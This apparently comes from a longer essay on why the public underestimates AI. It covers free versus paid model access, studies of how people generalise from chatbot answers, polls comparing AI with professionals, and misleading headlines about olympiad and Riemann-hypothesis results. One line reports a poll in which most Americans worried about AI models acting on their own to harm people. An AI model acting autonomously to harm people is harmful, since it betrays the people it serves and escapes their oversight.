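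In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 51% did not use chatbots. Without direct experience, these people must have learned what they believe about chatbots from others.

### Which model answers

For most of 2025, people who asked ChatGPT a hard question usually asked one of its weaker models. Reasoning models had been far ahead in mathematics and science since late 2024, but users had to pick them from a menu. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% before the release to 7% after it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, the share rose from 7% to 24%.

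Most of the others had stayed with GPT-4o, which was far behind the reasoning model o3 on the Diamond science questions. Altman's figures cover a single day, so they understate how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. Even so, most free users had probably seen little or nothing of the models behind that year's best results.

GPT-5 narrowed the gap by automatically sending some questions to a reasoning model, but free users soon lost this feature. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*, OpenAI made the faster GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users in December 2025, and they again had to choose reasoning from a menu.

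The gap was especially clear in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on the olympiad problems in Cline's test. According to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), only paying customers could use Sol that month, and free users' ordinary chats still ran on an older model. A free user who read about the perfect scores and tried an olympiad problem would have tested a different model.

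In August, free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the same family, with a button that makes it reason for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* warned that there was still a real difference in quality between the free and paid models, and that many people miss it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". It cited an earlier Instant model that had got a data analysis completely wrong. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than what free users had before. Both points are true, and a free user could easily have noticed the improvement without realising how much better the paid model was.

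Free users may not have missed much on everyday factual questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in a test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with the previous free model. The difference between Luna and Sol probably matters more for long proofs and programs, which few people request.

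Weaker models are a less convincing explanation now than they were in 2025. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that free users would get GPT-6 too. In late November, OpenAI began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to the main chat page (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). But people with the same access can use it very differently. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the models did seven times as much reasoning for a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile as for the median Plus subscriber.

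### Predicting one answer from another

People see a few of a chatbot's answers and guess how it would do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they make these guesses. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers never named a model. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

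For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change how well people expected it to do on the other. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy wouldn't usually change people's minds about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a program that learned which pairs were likely to change people's minds, and showed participants more of those.

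They then trained a small language model on the participants' answers to predict how people would react to any pair. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question also mattered. If a model answered an easy question about colours correctly, people would probably not change their minds about its chemistry, but they were more likely to if it got that question wrong.

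The last step was to compare people's predicted beliefs with the questions that eight real models got right. If a person gives the model a probability *b* of answering correctly, the score for that question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* sets how much misplaced confidence matters. An *α* of 1 suits someone who would rely on the model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong. An *α* of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, perhaps because the question is about medicine. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that 1 is the maximum.

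GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) when *α* was 1, but the worst (0.379) when *α* was 99, below the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, so a better model may do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

The difference behind that conclusion is small. When *α* is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. A score of 0.379 therefore means people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The rescaling also hides that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. It is safer to conclude that people were bad at predicting where any of the models would fail.

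The experiment found that people were overconfident in AI, the opposite of expectations lagging behind its abilities. In one example, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then got wrong. But judging a model from one answer can also make people underestimate it if that answer is bad.

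### The chatbot that couldn't count letters

In 2024 people often made fun of chatbots for claiming that "strawberry" has two r's. Language models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters, and not letter by letter. This made it harder for them to count letters, for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability. But a person who can write proofs can also count the r's in "strawberry", so anyone who judges a chatbot as they would a person will conclude that it can't write proofs.

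Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot can write proofs. They expect a chatbot that can write proofs to miscount letters 1% of the time, and one that can't to miscount them 30% of the time. After seeing one miscount, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.30), or about 3%. A correct count should raise it only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.70), or about 59%. This reasoning is sound, and it would produce the pattern Vafa and colleagues found, in which wrong answers influence people more than right ones.

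The mistake is to assume that chatbots that can write proofs hardly ever miscount. If they miscount 20% of the time, one miscount should lower the estimate only to 40%. Someone who made the first calculation in 2024 and never tried again could still believe that AI is hopeless at mathematics.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested this more directly in another paper first released in 2024. They found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that people find hard, and so read too much into its failures on tasks that are easy for humans and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parents advice, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer that was unlike anything a person would have given than after an equally unhelpful answer that was more like a person's.

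This evidence suggests that people who hear about an AI proof will become too optimistic about AI's other abilities, and people who see a miscount will become too pessimistic. Pessimism may be more common, because errors are easy to come across in everyday use and very few people see a proof they can follow. Neither paper measured which is more common. Both papers used models that are now long out of date, and people may since have learned how uneven AI's abilities are. Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating their survey over time for that reason.

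### Tasks that seem to suit a machine

People also have views about which tasks suit machines before they see a machine's answers. In 2019, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann published six studies, four in online laboratories with more than 1,400 participants and two in the field with more than 56,000. They found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice, than with those that seem objective, such as analysing data. Presenting a task as more objective increased people's trust in algorithms for it. People seemed to think that algorithms lacked the abilities that subjective tasks require.

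A YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. Respondents said how AI compares with professionals on 22 tasks today and how they expected it to compare in ten years. The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers for some of the tasks.

| Task | AI is better now | AI is worse now | AI will be better in ten years | AI will be worse in ten years |
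|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Predicting weather | 33% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Diagnosing illness | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |
| Stand-up comedy | 8% | 55% | 10% | 49% |

Driving and surgery are exceptions, since both rank near the bottom although neither is subjective. People may be thinking of the physical danger, or of how few robots they have seen do either job.

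Two thirds of respondents said AI was level with or ahead of professionals at translation, including 20% who said it was about equal. That is reasonable, and the 2025 translation contest supports it for several major languages. On software, 54% put AI level or ahead and 23% weren't sure. Those answers are also defensible, because AI performs so differently on test tasks and on ordinary work.

The answers about the future are much harder to defend. The share who put AI ahead of professionals was no more than nine points higher for 2036 than for now on any of the 22 tasks. On software it was only three points higher, which could be chance, since about 750 people rated each task. Many respondents apparently expect AI to compare no better with professionals in 2036 than it does now. Yet in the ten years before the survey, machine translation went from stitching phrases together to matching many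 professionals.

This supports the idea that the public underestimates future progress, and it covers translation, for which there seems to be no other public forecast. But these answers are opinions on a vague scale, and nobody will be able to settle them the way LEAP settles its questions. Some respondents may have meant that a machine will never be the right choice to write a novel, however well it writes.

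### Is a proof just more calculation?

People who think objective tasks suit machines may assume that computers mastered mathematics long ago. To them, an AI winning an olympiad medal would seem no more remarkable than a calculator adding correctly. They might guess today's scores correctly but see no advance, because they would have guessed the same scores for a computer in 2010.

This is plausible, because the difference between calculating and proving isn't obvious to someone who has never written a proof. A computer from 2010 could have tried millions of starting boards in the olympiad's blackboard problem, but it could not have produced the idea of looking at the exponents of the primes. Someone who has seen only the question and a correct final answer can't tell whether the machine calculated the answer or proved it.

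There is little evidence on this idea. YouGov's list doesn't include mathematics, and Castelo and colleagues did their research before language models could write proofs. People who thought computers had mastered mathematics would probably have forecast higher FrontierMath scores than LEAP's public sample did, but LEAP had told participants how low the best score was, which would have corrected that belief.

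A survey could test the idea by asking whether computers in 2010, in 2020 and today could multiply two 20-digit numbers, and whether they could solve a new olympiad problem that requires a proof. If many people answered "yes" to both questions for all three dates, that would explain why news of a proof doesn't impress them. It would also mean that they overestimate what earlier computers could do in mathematics, rather than underestimate what AI can do now.

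### How people think AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about chatbots. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed their data. Asked what an AI system is doing when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes the answers. Only 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, which the survey counted as the correct answer. The share was similar among regular users, at 27%.

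Someone who thinks AI looks up answers in a database should expect it to do well on exams, since the answers already exist somewhere, and to fail on problems nobody has solved. They would be unimpressed by a high score on graduate-level science questions and would not have predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. Mishra concludes instead that people who think AI retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. Both conclusions could be right, because someone could trust a chatbot too much on today's facts and expect too little of it in research. Both are inferences, since the survey didn't ask about either.

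Some of the 45% may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web before they answer, and if so they were partly right. People who give the official answer can describe the mechanism correctly and still make bad forecasts, especially since developers now train reasoning models to solve problems as well as to imitate text. That answer may have misled the mathematician on LEAP's panel who doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics.

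Other people think some abilities require subjective experience. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 whether AI could do various jobs as well as a person without being able to feel or perceive anything. Most of the public thought that an AI therapist, judge or author of complex books would need subjective experience. Most researchers did not think so for any of the jobs. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%. Anyone who believes that these jobs require subjective experience and that AI lacks it will conclude that AI can't yet do them as well as a person, without looking at anything it has produced.

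Something similar may apply to creativity. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work in AI. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The respondents came from mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-sharing site, so these percentages don't represent any country. If many people do hold this view, they may expect less of AI in research mathematics, though few of them may think of mathematics as creative work.

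### Are people judging usefulness instead?

These explanations all assume that people are trying to estimate what AI can do. People may instead be judging how useful it is to them, and their own experience is better evidence of that than any benchmark. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and birthday messages gains nothing when it becomes able to prove theorems. If that person thinks AI has barely improved since 2024, they may be right about the tasks they use it for.

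The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in February 2026 that a product people use a couple of times a week at most hasn't changed their lives. OpenAI attributes this limited use to a gap between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans thought this explanation was a way to avoid admitting that the company doesn't clearly have a product people need. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as a sign of productivity, when it mainly benefits OpenAI. The company cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use those features more and save more time, so the survey can't show that other people would benefit as much.

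The launch of GPT-5 gives this view some support. It gave far more people access to AI reasoning, yet Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes users as confused, and angry that OpenAI had removed older models they were attached to. The article attributes the muted response to how few people make full use of AI. Another possible explanation is that people were already using AI for what they wanted, which didn't include solving hard problems.

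How useful people find AI can't fully explain their low estimates, though. LEAP asked respondents to forecast a benchmark score and paid them for accuracy, so someone who thought FrontierMath irrelevant to daily life had no reason to forecast a lower number. YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals, not to say whether they found it useful. People who don't know the answer to such a question may still fall back on how they feel about AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 56% of the public saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed, and people with that attitude may also rate its abilities low.

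A survey could separate the two explanations by asking the same people how useful they find AI and what share of a given set of problems the best current model can solve, with a prize for the closest estimate. If people who find AI useless still estimate the share accurately, they don't underestimate its abilities but get little value from it. If their estimates are far too low despite the prize, they underestimate what it can do.

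To look for the cause, researchers could then give a random half of a group of free users the best model for a few months, and show some people in each half an expert checking the model's work on hard problems. If access alone raised people's estimates, weaker models would be part of the explanation. If only the people who watched the expert changed their minds, the cause would be that everyday requests don't reveal what AI can do. OpenAI changed what free users could easily use in August 2025 and again that December, but nobody seems to have published a survey of the same users' beliefs before and after either change.

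## What people hear: news coverage, company claims and test scores

People who never give a chatbot a hard problem can still hear in the news that AI has solved one. The share of US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to surveys cited in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's HAI research institute. But much of what they hear may be about jobs, investment or mistakes. In July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reported that 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. News of what AI does well usually starts as a test score in a company's announcement, and general readers have trouble judging either the score or the company.

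### "Humans beat AI"

When two AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, AFP's headline was *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) and Popular Science's was *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Both are accurate, since five of the 630 contestants scored 42 and the AI systems scored 35. But 563 contestants, or 89%, scored less than 35, so "AI beats most of the world's best maths students" would have been just as accurate and left the opposite impression.

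Both articles give the scores, so anyone who read past the headline could work out what had happened. AFP also reported that the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, which is a good reason for caution.

Popular Science went further and said AI is bad at mathematics because it lacks the logical ability that complex problems require. As evidence, it showed ChatGPT multiplying 4,596 by 4,859 and getting 22,325,364 instead of 22,331,964, an error of 0.03%. But this mistake is very weak evidence about the experimental systems that had just written five complete proofs, and those proofs were strong evidence against the magazine's explanation. A reader could easily finish the article more doubtful about AI and mathematics than before.

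Some outlets took a different line. Gizmodo's headline was about chatbots claiming gold. A year later, when AI systems got full marks, as did seven of the 666 students, The Standard's headline was that AI had caught up with humans.

In August 2026, Scientific American reported in a headline that AI hadn't solved the Riemann hypothesis, and mentioned Claude's "significant progress on a related problem" in the line below. A headline like that can stop a false rumour, but someone who reads nothing else learns only that AI failed at something.

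### What AI news is about

To learn what most news coverage is like, researchers use content analysis, sorting a large sample of articles by subject or source. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen sorted 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

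Those figures are from before ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to what people read now. They also don't separate news about what AI can do from news about the AI business. An article about a product launch might describe the product's abilities, its price or the workers it could replace. A more useful analysis would count articles that report a result on a specific task separately from those about business, jobs, harms and policy. It would also record how many of the articles reporting results include how well people do on the same task.

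### Why a score means little to most readers

A score of 50% on FrontierMath was more than twice the average for teams of strong undergraduates and specialists, who had an afternoon and internet access. A reader who doesn't know this will probably judge the score by the only scale they have, that of school exams, where 50% is poor.

Knowing the name of the test may not help. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, whose problems had none. A journalist could write an accurate story from either score, but the two stories would give very different impressions of the same model.

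A comparison with people makes a score easier to grasp, but the result depends on which people. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on the US bar exam for lawyers, and newspapers repeated the claim widely. Eric Martínez, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later showed that the comparison relied on a February sitting, when many of the candidates have already failed once. He estimated that the same answers put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and about the 48th among those who passed.

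Test makers also keep replacing their tests, and each new one starts with low scores. OpenAI's o1 got 77% on the Diamond science questions in September 2024, and about 8% on Humanity's Last Exam when that test came out a few months later. Anyone who saw both numbers without an explanation might have thought AI was getting worse. In programming, OpenAI has withdrawn its support for two successive versions of SWE-bench. A newspaper would have trouble finding a single test it could use to chart five years of progress.

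Even on a test that stays in use, scores rise in small steps. The best scores on Diamond went from 87% to 92%, 95% and 96% in little more than a year. Each gain is too small to make much of a news story, and the combined gain is no longer new by the time it is large enough to report.

Errors in unfamiliar numbers are also hard to notice. The highlights at the start of Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion list the experts' forecast for 2030 as 80% of US working hours assisted by generative AI, compared with 10% for the public. The experts' median forecast was 18%, as the chapter later states. The mistake turns a gap of eight percentage points into one of 70, in a report that journalists use as a reference.

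Hours are easier to picture than percentages, which may be one reason why METR's time-horizon graph reached local radio, though in a garbled form.

### Two matches that anyone could follow

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind estimates that more than 200 million people watched. Most of them can't have been able to judge the moves, but they knew that a great player had lost.

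Changhoon Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had watched the AlphaGo match and found that it had shocked and frightened many of them. The group was small, and people who chose to watch were probably more interested than most. Still, a rise from 92% to 95% on a science test probably wouldn't have the same effect.

The matches made progress look more sudden than it was, because the wider public had missed most of the build-up. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, but he lost one game and drew two, so the machine was already close. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before it played Lee.

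The olympiad can't produce the same sort of moment, because the AI systems don't sit in the hall with the students and the companies announce their scores after the exams are over. A system also can't beat a student who has full marks, because 42 is the maximum. "Humans beat AI" may have appealed to headline writers in 2025 partly because it made a comparison of marks sound like a match.

### Who makes the announcement

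Companies that sell AI announce most of the results. *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), an article on the US sports and culture site Defector, opens with the writer finding Alpöge's sentence about the Riemann hypothesis online. The writer thought it didn't mean anything and "could have been pre-IPO", the sort of thing a company might put out before selling its shares to the public.

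People have good reasons to react like this. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk aloud about what a camera was showing it. Google later confirmed that it had made the video with still images and written prompts. OpenAI's mistaken announcement about ten Erdős problems followed in October 2025. The bar exam claim was subtler, because the score was genuine but looked better than it should have because of the people it was compared with.

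Surveys find little trust in companies that build or use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% had no trust. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build. As an AI company, Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust.

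These surveys ask whether companies will behave well, not whether they tell the truth about what their models can do. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of US adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, while 71% thought they were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances. Many people must have thought both, and they may distrust a company's motives but still believe its scientific claims.

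People can also accept that AI is better at a task and still not want to depend on it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked what people would prefer to rely on for medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. In that case, 81% preferred AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. These answers show that people want a second opinion, not that they think AI is inaccurate.

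General questions about trusting "AI" are harder still to interpret. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted it little or not at all, but respondents have different things in mind. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, not how well AI performs, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed that there were more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

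Some readers also don't know the company. Caltech researchers found that 74% of registered voters in their sample had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude. When the Riemann news came five months later, many people would not have recognised the product behind it.

Ignoring such news can be sensible, but it leaves people with a picture of AI that is well out of date. If a company makes ten announcements and overstates four, a reader who dismisses all ten is wrong six times, two more than a reader who believes them all. Dismissing them may still be better for someone deciding whether to buy the company's shares or trust its medical advice, where believing a false claim could do harm.

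Readers can judge a claim better by asking how someone could check it. Nobody has to trust Anthropic to accept the Riemann proof, because anyone can run the Lean files. The olympiad's organisers and Epoch AI have checked other results, but there is nothing to rerun in a promotional video. A reader who doesn't know what Lean is, or who Epoch AI are, will see a computer-checked proof and an edited video as just two things an AI company released.

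### Does a task stop counting once a machine can do it?

People who work on AI often complain that once a machine can do something, the public decides that it never took intelligence. This is called the *AI effect*. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of the field, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, from the same year, quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

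Changing one's mind in this way can be reasonable. Hofstadter guessed in the same book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as proof of general intelligence had learned that a program can beat the best players without it.

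Most of the evidence for the AI effect consists of stories like these, but Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published experiments on a related idea in 2023. Some participants read about advances in AI, and others read about something unrelated, such as trees. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to how essential qualities that seem distinctively human, such as personality or morality, are to being human. The experiments didn't test whether people think less of a particular skill after a machine acquires it. To test that, researchers could ask people how much intelligence it takes to prove a famous conjecture, tell a random half of them that AI has done it, and ask everyone again.

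On the day the Riemann proof was announced, Yates (2026) argued in Live Science, in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, that mathematicians need to rethink which questions and answers matter and put humans back at the centre. Brumfiel (2026), reporting for US public radio in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone will ever understand the proof. Mathematicians had the same complaint about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, so these reactions are not necessarily a retreat from "AI can't prove it" to "a proof isn't what matters".

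The AI effect can't explain why people's forecasts were too low, because it concerns what people call intelligence, and LEAP asked them for a score on a named test. It could help explain why someone who knows about a result isn't impressed by it.

### Autumn 2026

If people underestimate AI mainly because they don't hear about its successes, the coverage in autumn 2026 should have changed their minds. The mathematics news spread well beyond science pages. *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (Sexton, 2026) covered the Riemann announcement for the conservative political site HotAir on the day it came out. The announcement was on national radio within a week. By December, the news had reached sports fans through Defector, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was publishing a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

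Some of this coverage was about conflict. In September, Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reported on a declaration by Fields Medal winners, who saw a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. It came a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Readers probably learn from a story like this that AI has become good at mathematics, since the headline calls it an invasion.

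Doubtful wording stayed in news coverage after the proof had been confirmed. "Claims" was the right word on 20 November, when nobody outside Anthropic had checked the proof. Two weeks later, long after the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had confirmed it, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still had "claim" in the line under the headline, although the headline called it a proof without qualification. The article also quotes Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said the institute hadn't decided what to do about the prize. Some readers may have taken this to mean that the proof was in doubt.

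In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI compares with humans at answering different kinds of questions.

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

The same people were almost evenly split on whether AI thinks better or worse than the average college professor (30% better, 29% worse). Some answers in this poll were clearly not judgments of ability. For instance, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so. The question about complex reasoning is less open to this problem, so it makes a better baseline.

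It is much less clear what people thought afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a poll that names the Riemann proof and asks who has heard of it. On 21 November, the day after the announcement, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI would one day solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, which AI had already been doing for months. People who had heard the news would presumably say yes, but so would optimists who had missed it, so the answers can't show how many people had heard. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 US citizens on 20–23 November whether AI is capable of research. That poll could become a useful baseline, but it can't show a change by itself, and many respondents answered before the news had had much time to spread.

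Other polls that autumn focused more on AI's dangers than its abilities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. People can become more worried because AI seems more capable, or because a story about an accident has made it seem less reliable, so rising concern doesn't show whether they now rate its abilities higher or lower.

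Past surveys suggest any change will be small. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who thought it was worse fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds moved to "about the same", and the share who thought AI was better barely changed. If three years of rapid progress moved opinion that little, a few weeks of news about prime numbers may not move it enough for a poll to detect. YouGov's July poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a second poll of the same size would have to differ by about six points to rule out chance.
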